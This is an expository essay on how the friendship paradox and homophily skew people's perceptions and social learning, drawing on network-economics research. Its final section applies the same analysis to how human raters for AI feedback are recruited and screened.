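Here d is the average number of friends, s_d is its standard deviation, s is the standard deviation of the trait, and ρ is the correlation between having the trait and having many friends. The identity that Bradley and colleagues applied to vaccine surveys is a special case of this formula. The square-root term in that identity is, like s_d/d, a standard deviation divided by a mean, for a variable that equals 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. People with many friends are more likely to enter other people's samples, much as people who are willing to answer are more likely to enter a survey.

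Under homophily, each group overestimates how common it is. But if drinking is more common among popular people and there is no homophily, drinkers and non-drinkers both overestimate how common drinking is. Lerman cites the friendship paradox as a reason why students overestimate how much their peers drink. That overestimate fits the second pattern, but it would also fit a general tendency to overestimate anything uncommon.

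In a small network, a belief held by a minority can look common to almost everyone else. Lerman takes the recorded friendships of a 34-member karate club and supposes that eight members, including well-connected ones, hold an unusual belief. For all but two of the other 26, at least half of their friends would then hold it. Lerman chose the eight to illustrate the effect, which is strongest when popular people hold the belief and most of their ties are to less popular people.

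On Twitter, a person's picture of the site comes from the accounts they follow. Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019) measured how this distorts perception in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, using posts from June to November 2014. They started with 100 users who had discussed California ballot measures and added accounts those users followed until they had 5,599. They then collected posts from this group and everyone it followed, more than 600,000 users in total. For each of 1,153 popular hashtags, they compared the share of all users who had used it with the average share among the accounts a person followed. The share among followed accounts was higher for 865 of the hashtags. For example, 3.1% of users had posted #ferguson, which referred to protests over a police shooting in Missouri, but on average 12.1% of the accounts a person followed had done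 so, which made the hashtag look about four times as popular as it was.

Two conditions together are enough to produce an overestimate of this kind:

- People who use the hashtag have more followers than average, as in the friendship paradox.
- Their followers tend to follow few other accounts.

The second condition matters because one account is a tenth of what someone sees if they follow ten accounts, but only a thousandth if they follow a thousand. About 2% of users posted #nyc, and about 2% posted #rt, a tag for seeking retweets. But on average, 4.3% of the accounts a user followed had posted #nyc, and only 0.8% had posted #rt. A hashtag looks rarer than it is when the people who post it have few followers, or have followers who follow many accounts.

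These figures describe what users could see, since nobody asked them what they believed. The researchers could also count followers only within a sample grown from 100 politically active users. An account looked popular if many people in that sample followed it, so some of the effect on political hashtags may be homophily of interests.

### Whether people allow for the filter

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this in a Bonn laboratory with a filter that participants fully understood. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three to show, it added one or two at random from the other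 side. It withheld the rest. Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before they could start.

In one task the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. A participant who had guessed "above" could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100, and so would be 70 on average. Including them gives an estimate of 110, while averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. In a control group, the computer displayed a 70 for each missing low number and a 130 for each missing high one, so these participants had the same information without having to infer it. Their median estimate was 110, compared with 120 among participants who had to infer the missing numbers.

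Enke scores each estimate from 0 (a full correction) to 1 (averaging only the visible numbers). Over eight tasks, the need to infer the missing numbers raised the average score by 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the statistical method. But for 60% of participants, the score that best described their answers was either 0 or 1, and very few consistently made a partial correction.

Most participants could have made the correction. When Enke asked directly for the expected average of ten draws that were all above 100 (or all below), almost 80% answered correctly. Many seem not to have thought of the missing numbers. Participants ignored them even when the computer withheld numbers at random, and neglected them more when the visible numbers were harder to average, although the missing ones were no harder to infer. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the average score from 0.50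 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Participants did no better after practicing on six tasks, even though they had seen the true answer each time.

People make a similar mistake when they learn from other people's investments. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect in an investment game, and it did more harm when the other investors were more sophisticated. This is probably because skilled investors turn down more of the bad projects, so the results others see look better than the projects on offer. Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people how the friends or results they see were selected, which probably makes neglect more common. But they can also consult the news and opinion polls, which Enke's participants could not.

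Some evidence suggests that people correct for a skewed circle of contacts, but only crudely. According to YouGov, a polling company, people whose experience suggests that a group's share of the population is very small or very large often suspect that their experience is unrepresentative, so they move their estimate towards 50%. This would explain why Americans overestimate so many small groups at once. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) lists Black, Latino, Muslim, Asian and Jewish Americans among these groups. *Network cognition* (Dessì, Gallo and Goyal, 2016) reports a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment and in a university research centre. Participants estimated how many connections other people had, and they overestimated how common most of the rare numbers were and underestimated how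 common most of the frequent ones were.

Moving estimates towards 50% corrects poorly for homophily. Consider the 10% minority in the table, with an excess of 0.3. If everyone moves a quarter of the way to 50%, a majority member's estimate rises from 7% to about 18%, which overshoots the true 10%. A minority member's estimate rises from 37% to about 40%, which is further from the truth. Lee and colleagues were puzzled by errors like the majority member's in their survey, and moving towards 50% seems to explain them at least as well as random noise does.

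### Misjudging how sorted a society is

To correct for homophily, people need some idea of how strong it is. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2022), in *Dispersed Behavior and Perceptions in Assortative Societies*, work out what happens when people assume that there is none and that they meet a representative sample of society. They call this error assortativity neglect. Their main example is spending on education. Each family's spending equals its income, plus β times the average spending in society, plus γ times the average spending among the people it meets. The first average matters because families compete for college places and jobs, and the second because children learn from their peers. Incomes follow a bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between the incomes of people who meet. For two families whose incomes differ by one unit, the gap in spending is

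with correct beliefs: 1 / (1 − γρ)

with assortativity neglect: 1 / (1 − (β + γ)ρ)

If β and γ are both 0.3 and ρ is 0.5, the gap is 1.18 with correct beliefs and 1.43 with neglect. Rich families see high spending around them, take it for the national norm and spend more to keep up. Poor families make the same mistake about the low spending around them and spend less. Each response then becomes part of what the neighbours see. Average spending doesn't change, but the false beliefs widen the gap by about a fifth. If β were negative, so that more education elsewhere made a family's own education less valuable, neglect would narrow the gap instead.

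Neglect also distorts beliefs about inequality, in two opposite ways. Neighbours have more similar incomes than the population does, which makes society look more equal than it is. But people usually have to infer incomes from spending, and part of the difference in spending comes from the fact that families have different neighbours. Someone who believes that everyone faces the same neighbours will put the whole difference down to income, and so will overestimate inequality. Frick and colleagues calculate the perceived variance of incomes as the true variance multiplied by

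(1 − ρ²) / (1 − (β + γ)ρ)²

This factor is 1.53 with the values above, but 0.83 if β and γ add up to only 0.1. The same neglect can therefore lead people to overestimate inequality in one society and underestimate it in another. Surveys find that underestimates are common in the United States and Britain, and overestimates in France and Germany. Frick and colleagues note that socioeconomic segregation is higher in the first two countries, as their model would suggest, but they do not treat this as a test of the model.

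People expect others to associate with their own kind, which is evidence against the assumption that they overlook sorting. Feltham and Christakis (2026), in *Cognitive Expectations of Homophily in Village Social Networks*, asked 10,072 adults in 82 Honduran villages whether particular pairs of people in their village had a tie. The villagers substantially overestimated homophily by wealth, ethnicity, gender and religion. An earlier paper on the same villages, *Cognitive representations of social networks in isolated villages* by Feltham, Forastiere and Christakis (2025), found that they also overestimated how much relatives interact.

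That makes the version of assortativity neglect in which people have no notion of homophily less plausible. It doesn't refute the theory as a whole, because the villagers were judging ties between other people in a place small enough to know well. A person can believe that similar people tend to befriend each other and still not think of it when guessing how the country votes, just as Enke's participants could work out the missing numbers but often didn't.

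Differing beliefs also don't prove that anyone has neglected anything. Chaudhuri, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Network Beliefs and Behavior with Peer Effects*, give an example in which a network is either dense or sparse and nobody knows which. People with many ties conclude that it is probably dense, and people with few ties that it is probably sparse. Both groups have used their evidence correctly, but they still disagree. To show neglect, a researcher has to compare people's beliefs with what they could have worked out from the evidence they had, as Enke did with the control group, and not just with the truth.

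### What a learner who knows the filter can do

The popularity filter is easier to undo on a site where follower counts are public. Alipourfard and colleagues simulated small polls of Twitter users to estimate how common each hashtag was. One method asked random users whether they had used the hashtag. Another picked users with probability proportional to the number of accounts they followed and asked what share of those accounts had used it. The second method is biased towards popular accounts, but its estimates vary less by chance because each answer summarises many people. It came closer to the truth for more than 80% of the hashtags. The researchers also describe a version that removes the bias by giving less weight to accounts with more followers, a simple case of the reweighting that survey researchers use.

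A learner has to know the excess e to correct for homophily. If groups have equally many contacts on average, a majority member can estimate the minority's true share by dividing its share of their contacts by 1 − e. In the example with a 10% minority and an excess of 0.3, this gives 7%/0.7, which is the correct 10%. A minority member whose contacts include a share H from the minority has to calculate (H − e)/(1 − e) instead, which gives (0.37 − 0.3)/0.7, also 10%.

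People can't work out e from their contacts alone, so they have to get its value from somewhere else. A person who finds that 37% of their contacts belong to their own group could be in a 10% minority with an excess of 0.3 or in a 37% minority with no homophily. A mistake about e distorts a minority member's estimate much more than a majority member's. With the 10% minority, if both assume an excess of 0.2, the majority member estimates the minority's share at about 9% and the minority member estimates it at 21%. If both assume 0.35, which is too high, as the Honduran villagers' expectations were, the estimates are about 11% and 3%.

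Majority members have too few minority contacts to make a reliable estimate. In this example, a majority member with 20 contacts would expect to know one or two members of the minority, and knowing one more or one fewer by chance changes the corrected estimate by about 7 percentage points. Under complete sorting, a majority member knows no one in the minority, so no correction can produce an estimate.

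## When homophily slows learning and when it helps

A person who looks once at a skewed circle of contacts gets a skewed picture. But people talk to their friends repeatedly, and those friends talk to others outside the circle. Whether this eventually undoes the skew depends a good deal on whether people learn each other's opinions, choices or the results of things they have tried.

### Averaging friends' opinions

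In *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, Golub and Jackson (2011) represent each person's opinion as a number, such as the probability that a policy will work. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with the average of their friends' opinions from the round before. As long as the network is connected, they all end up agreeing, and homophily affects how long that takes.

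Take the two equally large parties from earlier, whose members have 80% of their ties within their own party. Suppose the average opinion is 70% in one party and 30% in the other. After one round the first party's average is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30, or 62%, and the other's is 38%. The gap has gone from 40 points to 24, which is 0.6 times as large, and it shrinks by the same factor in every later round:

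gap after t rounds = λ^t × initial gap

With λ at 0.6, the gap falls below one point after 8 rounds. If 95% of ties were within the party, λ would be 0.9 and this would take 36 rounds. (Differences within each party hardly matter in a large network, because everyone averages over many friends and those differences mostly cancel out in the first round.)

For any number of groups, Golub and Jackson define λ using a table in which each row shows how one group's ties divide among all the groups. λ is the table's second-largest eigenvalue, which they call spectral homophily. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which one round of averaging multiplies a particular pattern of opinions. The largest is always 1 and corresponds to all groups agreeing, since averaging doesn't change opinions that already agree. The second-largest corresponds to the disagreement that fades most slowly. With two groups, λ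 equals the sum of their own-group shares minus 1, which is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 for the two parties. For the 10% minority in the earlier table, with an excess of 0.3, it is 0.37 + 0.93 − 1 = 0.3. Spectral homophily and Coleman's index are always equal for two groups whose members have equally many ties.

In a large network of n people, the number of rounds needed for agreement is roughly log n / log(1/λ), give or take a factor of two. It doesn't depend on how many friends each person has, because the averages stay the same if everyone doubles their friends and keeps the same mix. By contrast, news that people pass on as soon as anyone tells them travels faster when people have more friends, and homophily barely slows it as long as enough ties cross between the groups. A divided society can therefore hear about an event quickly and still take a long time to agree on what it means.

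Golub and Jackson use voting to show how the delay can do harm. The following example applies their formulas to invented numbers. A majority group makes up 70% of voters, and everyone wants whichever policy is better. At first, 40% of the majority and 90% of the minority have evidence for the better policy. That is 55% of all voters, so an immediate vote would choose it. If they talk for one round first, with λ at 0.6, members of the majority put the chance that this policy is better at 46%, and they vote it down. After two rounds they put the chance at 49.6% and still vote against it, and after three they put it at 51.8% and vote for it. With λ at 0.9, the vote would go wrong after each of the first ten rounds.

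Some real disagreements fade much more slowly than this. Golub and Jackson cite polls on whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. In October 2004, 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats believed that it had. Sixteen months later the figures were 41% and 7%, so the gap had only fallen from 38 points to 34. Homophily alone is unlikely to explain this. If people averaged their friends' opinions once a month, λ would have to be about 0.993, which for two equal parties means that only about one tie in 290 crosses between them. People probably also hold on to their initial views. Golub and Jackson analyse a variant in which everyone keeps giving some weight to their initial opinion, and the groups never fully agree.

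Some laboratory evidence supports the averaging rule. In *Learning in Networks* (2023), participants received private information, made a guess, saw their neighbours' guesses and revised their own over several rounds. Diverse beliefs were more likely to persist in the network with homophily than in the other two networks tested, as the averaging rule predicts.

### When slow agreement is useful

In Golub and Jackson's model, delay is only a disadvantage. If nobody has too much influence, the eventual consensus in a large network is about as accurate as if someone had pooled all the evidence at the start. But people can also agree on something false, in which case slower agreement may be better.

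In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2017) study people who act one after another and assume that every earlier choice was based only on private information. Many of those choices partly copy still earlier ones, so the first few people's information gets counted repeatedly. The probability that everyone herds on the wrong action is higher when the network has more links and when its groups are more integrated. In partly segregated networks, groups that began with conflicting information can keep disagreeing, so they are not all wrong together. In the paper's experiment, participants gained twice as much accuracy from social learning on sparser networks as on denser ones. This supports the claim about the number of links but doesn't directly test the one about segregation.

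Stein and Frey (2025), in *How Homophily Can Improve Collective Decision-Making in Diverse Teams*, similarly argue, using a simulation, that homophily limits communication within a team and so can keep it from settling on an answer before it has explored enough alternatives. Some delay can also help when conditions change. If everyone quickly adopts the best current action, nobody is doing anything else when a different action becomes better. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2023), in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, find that when conditions change fast enough, networks with only fast links do little better in the long run than random choice, while networks that also have some slow links can do much better. Their result is about the speed of links, not the similarity of the people they join, so it applies to homophily only if ties between groups tend to be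 the slow ones.

### Learning only from those who tried

Evidence often exists only after someone tries something, but all of these models assume it already exists and only has to be shared. Aybas and Jackson (2026) include the choice to try something in their model in *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily*. People choose between a safe option, such as a minimum-wage job, and a risky one, such as university. The safe option has a payoff of 0, and the risky option has a payoff of either 1 for everyone or 0 for everyone. People initially believe that the risky payoff is 1 with probability p.

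People do know what trying the risky option would cost them. They belong to one of two groups, greens or blues. In each group, some people face no cost and the rest, called high-cost, face a positive cost. High-cost greens face a cost above p, so they choose the safe option unless they learn something encouraging. High-cost blues face a cost of no more than p, so they try the risky option unless they learn something discouraging.

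Each new cohort sees what d friends from the previous one chose, what it cost them and whether they came out ahead. A friend with no cost is no help, because such people always try the risky option and can't lose by it. A high-cost friend who tried it shows whether it pays 1, since they come out ahead only if it does. A high-cost friend who chose the safe option provides no result for the risky one. Their choice may suggest that the risky option is bad, but it can never persuade a green to try it.

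Suppose the risky option does pay 1 and is worth its cost to everyone. Let g(t) be the share of high-cost greens in cohort t who take it, h the probability that a green's friend is also green, and π_g and π_b the shares of greens and blues who are high-cost. Aybas and Jackson concentrate on the case where blues' costs are so low that all of them take a risky option that pays. Then

g(t) = 1 − (1 − [h·π_g·g(t−1) + (1 − h)·π_b])^d

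The square bracket is the probability that any one friend is a high-cost person who tried the risky option. One such friend is enough, so a green plays safe only if all d friends fail to be one. (Here h is simply a share of friends. It equals the greens' share of the population when there is no homophily.)

If greens have only green friends, h is 1 and the blues drop out of the equation. While few people have tried the risky option, the number who try it is then multiplied by about π_g × d from one cohort to the next. If π_g is 0.6 and each person has one friend, the multiplier is 0.6 and people eventually stop trying it. With two friends, the multiplier is 1.2 and the practice spreads until 56% of high-cost greens take the risky option. But if nobody in one cohort tries it, nobody in the next will either.

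Aybas and Jackson call this sample herding. Members of a group all stick to one action because the people they observe provide no results from the other. In the more familiar kind of herding, people ignore their own information because they infer from others' choices that those others must know something. Sample herding can happen even when people ignore nothing, because the evidence that would change their minds may be in the other group, where everyone can be herding on the opposite action at the same time.

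### One friend, two friends, five friends

Aybas and Jackson illustrate their result with π_g at 0.6 and π_b at 0.3. The example starts with a cohort in which no high-cost green has tried the risky option, and each green has one friend. If 80% of friends are green, the next cohort can learn only from blues, and g(1) is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The cohort after that can also learn from greens, so g(2) is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.06, or about 9%. The share settles just below 12%. If only 20% of friends are green, the share starts at 24% and settles at 27%, so homophily more than halves the number of greens who benefit.

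With two friends each and 80% of them green, g(1) is 1 − 0.94², or 12%, and g(2) is 22%. The share keeps rising for a long time and eventually overtakes that of the less homophilous group. The table extends the calculation and adds the case of five friends.

| Friends each | Share of friends who are green | Cohort 1 | Cohort 3 | Cohort 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
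| 1 | 80% | 6% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 20% | 42% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 30% | 51% | 53% |
| 5 | 20% | 75% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 80% | 27% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

The switch happens because a green friend is more likely than a blue one to be high-cost, but less likely to have tried the risky option. In the long run, homophily helps greens if π_g × g is greater than π_b, so that a random green friend is more likely than a random blue one to be a high-cost person with a result to report. At the point of balance, g equals π_b/π_g, which is 0.5 here. Both kinds of friend are then informative with probability π_b, so g must also equal 1 − (1 − π_b)^d. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for d gives the threshold:

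d = log base (1 − π_b) of (π_g − π_b)/π_g

With these values, the threshold number of friends is the logarithm of 0.5 to base 0.7, or about 1.9. Homophily therefore hurts greens with one friend and helps those with two or more. If π_g is no larger than π_b, homophily never helps greens, however many friends they have.

In this model, homophily has little practical benefit when people have only two friends to learn from. Two is barely above the threshold, so raising the green share of friends from 20% to 80% adds only about two percentage points in the long run. The more homophilous group is also behind for nine cohorts before it catches up. That is about a decade if a cohort is a school year group, and more than two centuries if it is a generation. The case for homophily is better when people have plenty of friends. With five, the group catches up in the third cohort and ends about ten points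 ahead.

Homophily has a different effect on the blues, who need to learn to avoid a risky option that pays nothing. High-cost blues try it unless they see a high-cost blue in the previous cohort, whose experience with the option (or unusual decision to avoid it) reveals that it is worthless. High-cost greens are a poor warning because many of them would play safe anyway. With two friends each, 88% of high-cost blues take the worthless option if a fifth of their friends are blue, compared with 58% if four fifths are.

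Aybas and Jackson suggest that policymakers could break sample herding by briefly subsidising or insuring the risky option. By their equation, whether the effect lasts depends on how many friends each person has. Suppose greens have only green friends, and a subsidy persuades every high-cost green in one cohort to try the risky option. With one friend each, the share of high-cost greens who try it falls to 60%, 36% and 22% in the next three cohorts and eventually to zero. With two friends each, the share falls but levels off at 56%.

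### Why another model gives the opposite result

Aybas and Jackson find that homophily is harmful when people have few friends and useful when they have many. Lobel and Sadler (2016) find nearly the reverse in *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning*. In their model, people decide one after another which of two options is better. Each person has some private evidence and a personal leaning towards one option, and sees what certain earlier people chose but not how those choices turned out.

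A choice made by someone with different tastes is hard to interpret. Lobel and Sadler give the example of a diner who prefers Japanese food. If she walks into a Japanese restaurant, her choice is weak evidence of its quality, because she would have gone there anyway unless she had strong evidence in favour of the Italian place nearby. Homophily helps people who can observe very few others, because they need each observation to be informative. In another of their examples, everyone sees only the previous person's choice, and neighbours in the chain always have opposite leanings. When the better option is the one a person leans against, that person chooses wrongly at least a quarter of the time, however long the chain grows. If everyone had the same leaning, the error rate would fall towards zero, because each person could copy the one before and occasionally do better using their own evidence.

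When people can observe many others, the danger is that the choices they see are redundant. If private evidence is never very strong and the crowd has similar tastes, the visible choices can come to outweigh anything an individual knows. Everyone then copies, and their choices reveal no new evidence. If tastes vary widely, there will always be somebody whose leaning roughly cancels the pull of the crowd and who therefore acts on private evidence. Homophily can remove this variety, but in the model only extreme homophily does so. Two camps that never observe each other can each get stuck on a wrong answer. If members of each camp continue indefinitely to see occasional choices from the other, both camps eventually learn the truth, although it may take a very long time.

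Aybas and Jackson attribute the disagreement to where the information comes from. In Lobel and Sadler's model, people receive private evidence whatever the network looks like, so having more friends only changes how well they can interpret it. In Aybas and Jackson's model, having more friends leads more people to try the risky option, which creates results for the next cohort to see. One relevant result is also conclusive in their model, so ten similar friends with the same result are no worse than one. Ten similar friends who all copied the same person, however, can be seriously misleading. Which model applies depends largely on whether people see outcomes or only choices.

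Both models also assume that people reason correctly about what they see, but experiments suggest they often don't. Nei and Vorjohann (2026), in *Selecting into social learning*, report that some uninformed participants refused to use valuable information from others, while some well-informed participants blindly followed the crowd. Such mistakes are a bigger problem for Lobel and Sadler's model, where people have to work out why someone with different tastes chose as they did. In the other model, a high-cost green only has to notice that somebody in the same position tried something and gained from it.

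### Similar in the respect that matters

In the basic version of Aybas and Jackson's model, being green is useful only as a rough guide to cost. An extension with many cost levels lets friendships depend on cost directly. If everyone has at least two friends, and no possible payoff falls between two friends' costs, then whatever is worthwhile for one friend is worthwhile for the other. The only stable outcome is then that everyone chooses as if they knew the payoff. Complete sorting by cost is therefore ideal for learning in this model, whereas complete sorting by colour can trap the greens.

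The two kinds of sorting can be hard for an observer to tell apart. Suppose greens and blues are equally numerous, 60% of greens and 30% of blues are high-cost, and people befriend only those with the same cost, regardless of colour. Greens make up two thirds of all high-cost people and about 36% of the others. On average, about 55% of a green's friends are then green, although nobody chose a friend by colour. A policy that forced an even mix of colours could easily replace some relevant friends with irrelevant ones.

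There is field evidence that people learn more from those in similar circumstances. In a randomised trial in Malawi, BenYishay and Mobarak compared ways of spreading two farming techniques, pit planting and composting. In some villages the messengers were government extension officers, in some a respected "lead farmer", and in others five ordinary "peer farmers". According to J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary from a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, messengers who could earn a small reward raised the use of the techniques by the following amounts, compared with villages that had no messengers:

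| Messenger | Pit planting | Composting |
|---|---|---|
| Peer farmers | 14 points | 39.1 points |
| Lead farmer | 7 points | 27.5 points |
| Extension officer | no increase | 12.6 points |

Similarity can't fully explain this result, because villages with peer farmers had five of them, while villages with a lead farmer had only one. Peer farmers also achieved little without a reward. Comparisons among peer farmers give better evidence, since they were most persuasive when their farms were close in size to those of the people they advised. But the trial didn't randomise farm size, so other differences between the farmers could partly explain this pattern.

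In *An experimental study of homophily in the adoption of health behavior* (2011), the sociologist Damon Centola controlled who was similar to whom. He set up a fitness website and gave each participant six "health buddies" (van der Leij describes the design in *Experimenting with Buddies*, 2011). The pattern of ties was the same in both conditions, but in one of them Centola matched buddies by sex, age and body mass index. He then introduced an online diet diary through a single participant, and whenever someone signed up, the site invited their buddies to do the same. Many more people adopted the diary in the matched networks. Obese participants gained the most from matching, even though it might have been expected to cut them off from the first user, who was not obese.

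Centola held the pattern of ties fixed to isolate the effect of having similar buddies. The experiment therefore excludes another effect of homophily, which in ordinary life divides a network into clusters and can trap a new habit in the group where it started. Van der Leij points out that signing up for a diary is a yes-or-no decision, so the result may not carry over to opinions that people form by averaging.

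Some departures from a random sample of sources are worth keeping. A random sample is right for estimating how common a view is, but someone deciding what to do may learn more from people in their own position, provided that some of them have tried the alternatives. Similarly, a pool of raters that mirrors the whole population might be poor at judging answers that only nurses will use.

For this reason, Aybas and Jackson's advice on mentoring depends on how many members of a group have already entered a profession. When hardly any have, newcomers gain most from mentors outside the group, who have more experience. Once enough members have entered, mentors from within the group become more useful. Public information can also help people learn without changing their friendships, but they recommend publishing success rates separately for people who face different obstacles. An overall rate is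 less useful to a student who would struggle at university, because it includes everyone who found it easy.

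## Who is recruited to judge AI answers, and who passes the screening

Before a company can tell whether its raters are a skewed sample, it has to decide whom they should stand for, which might be the public, its own customers or a profession such as nursing. Once it has chosen a target population, the formula that separates exposure from friending bias also works for raters:

representation = (share of rater pool / share of target population) × (1 − selection bias)

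A group's representation is 1 when its share of the accepted ratings equals its share of the target population. The first factor in representation is the group's exposure, which depends on recruitment. Selection bias is one minus the ratio of the group's share of the accepted ratings to its share of the pool, which is everyone who applies for the work.

At a hypothetical company, people over 50 make up 30% of users, 15% of the rater pool and 9% of accepted ratings. Their exposure is 15/30, or 0.5, and their selection bias is 1 − 9/15, or 0.4. Their representation is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.3, so the company has 30% as many ratings from them as a representative sample would contain.

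Selection bias can build up in stages. If over-fifties are 15% of applicants, 12% of those who pass the entry tests and 9% of the ratings that survive quality checks, the tests preserve 80% of their share and the later stages preserve 75% of what remains. In this case recruitment would help more than fixing either stage. Removing selection bias altogether would raise representation to 0.5, while recruiting a pool that matches the users would raise it to about 0.65. (The formula seems to give 0.6, but selection bias changes with the make-up of the pool. Each applicant over 50 currently supplies 0.56 accepted ratings for every one from a younger applicant. At that rate, over-fifties would supply 19% of the ratings if they were 30% of the pool, and their selection bias would fall to 0.35.)

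When groups have different tastes, underrepresenting one of them can change which answer wins. If 80% of over-fifties and 40% of everyone else prefer answer A to answer B, 52% of users prefer A. In the company's data, where over-fifties supply 9% of the ratings, only 44% of ratings favour A, and the reward model learns to score B higher.

### Resemblance to the selector

A group can be scarce among raters without any homophily. People over 50, for example, might never see the advertisement, or might have better-paid work. To tell whether candidates get in because they resemble the selectors, one can imagine equally competent selectors with a different outlook. If they would admit different candidates, the selection is based on similarity; otherwise it depends on something else, such as skill or spare time.

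Homophily, in the ordinary social sense, affected the prompts used to develop InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that most of the prompts for their reward model came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, those customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, and the researchers acknowledge that this tilted the group towards the company's networks. This affected which prompts raters saw, but not who judged the answers.

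Volunteers are a less clear case. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and volunteers wrote and ranked the conversations in OpenAssistant, a public dataset. These volunteers probably resemble AI developers more than the general public does, because volunteers and developers both tend to be interested in AI. But the organisers don't choose them, and different organisers would probably attract much the same people, unless word spreads mainly through the organisers' friends. This looks more like selection by interest, although it could leave the same gaps in the data.

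### What candidates had to pass

Paid raters usually have to pass an entry test. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A year later, Meta gave four tests to candidates applying to rate answers for its open model, which *Llama 2* (2023) describes in an appendix.

| What the tests measured | InstructGPT | Llama 2 |
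|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the researchers on sensitive content | 75% | 80%, in a test that also included ranking answers |
| Agreement with the researchers on which answers are better | 75% | More than 26 of 31 questions, some of which asked for grades |
| Quality of the candidate's own written answers, as marked by the researchers | 6 out of 7 | 4 out of 5, then an average above 4 in a further test |
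| Language skills | – | 90% on the first part, an average of 4 on the other two |
| Topics and cultural groups for which the candidate felt able to spot sensitive speech | Self-assessment | – |

InstructGPT's pass marks were soft, and the researchers made the final choice by judgement.

The agreement tests are designed to select candidates whose judgements resemble the team's. A team with different views about what is offensive would write a different answer key, and different candidates would pass. Replacing the team would have much less effect on who passes a grammar test. The agreement tests don't select for similar background directly, though similar judgement and similar background may well go together.

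A high pass mark can turn a small difference in outlook into a large difference in who gets the job. To pass on Llama 2's 31 questions, a candidate has to match the team on at least 27, or 87%. If the questions are independent, a candidate who matches the team on 90% of such questions passes 81% of the time, while an equally careful one who matches it on 80% passes 23% of the time. If all the over-fifties in the invented company were like the second candidate and everyone else like the first, over-fifties would make up 15% of applicants but under 5% of those who pass, a selection bias of 0.68.

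OpenAI's raters differed from its staff in some ways. In a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and 89% had a university degree. Two of the 19 had stopped at high school, compared with 39% of American adults. If American adults were the target population, that group's representation would be about 0.27, counting people instead of ratings. The survey covered only people who had already passed the screening, so it can't show how much recruitment and screening each contributed to this mix.

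Ouyang and colleagues checked the screening by hiring a second set of raters from the same suppliers without testing them. These raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on, so the screening probably didn't pick out people with an unusual taste for the new model. But the check can't detect a problem with exposure, because if contractors from these suppliers differ from users, both sets of raters will differ in the same way. The comparison was also an easy one, since most people would prefer a model that follows instructions to one that often doesn't.

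*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent account from Meta, explains how the company trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It lists data vendors, user-experience researchers and content specialists among the people who gave feedback, and it describes the rating tasks in detail. But its account of annotation doesn't cover entry tests or the raters' backgrounds, so readers can't work out either factor in the formula.

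### Careless or merely different

Agreement tests are useful because they keep out people who click without reading. Developers worried about careless raters early on. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues sent Scale AI about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves as examples, and found that low agreement complicated Scale's quality control. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists two standard criteria for screening raters, agreement with each other and agreement with experts. Careless raters will do badly on both, but careful raters with unusual views may also do badly.

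Researchers often disagree with each other too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time, while researchers matched each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Someone who disagrees with a researcher on a quarter of such pairs may therefore be as careful as the researcher's own colleagues. On comparisons the researchers had discussed with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. That suggests that many of the disagreements came from oversights or unclear criteria, unless people were deferring to their colleagues.

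InstructGPT's screening doesn't seem to have made its raters agree more with each other. Screened raters agreed 72.6% of the time and unscreened raters 77.3%. This is odd, because screening should raise agreement whether it removes careless people or selects like-minded ones. Perhaps the two groups judged different material, or perhaps selecting people alert to sensitive content brought in a wider range of views. The result is weak support for the idea that screening mainly removed careless raters.

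Checks on which careless and dissenting raters behave differently would give better evidence. If a company shows someone the same pair again a few weeks later, a careless rater will often reverse the verdict, while a dissenter will mostly repeat it. Only the careless rater should miss questions with a provable answer, such as which of two sums is correct. A company could also mark the same test against a second key, written by users with a different outlook from the staff's. Careless candidates would fail against both keys, while those who fail only against the first are competent people whom the company rejected for their views.

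Pooling verdicts can also help distinguish carelessness from differences of opinion, because it tends to cancel out independent slips but not shared opinions. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority verdict of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If every departure from the researchers' view had been an independent slip, and all pairs had been equally hard, agreement would have risen to about 81%. So slips explain part of the disagreement. The rest could reflect views that the raters shared and the researchers didn't, or pairs that everybody found hard. Running the same calculation on the candidates who failed the test would be more informative, since their carelessness is in question.

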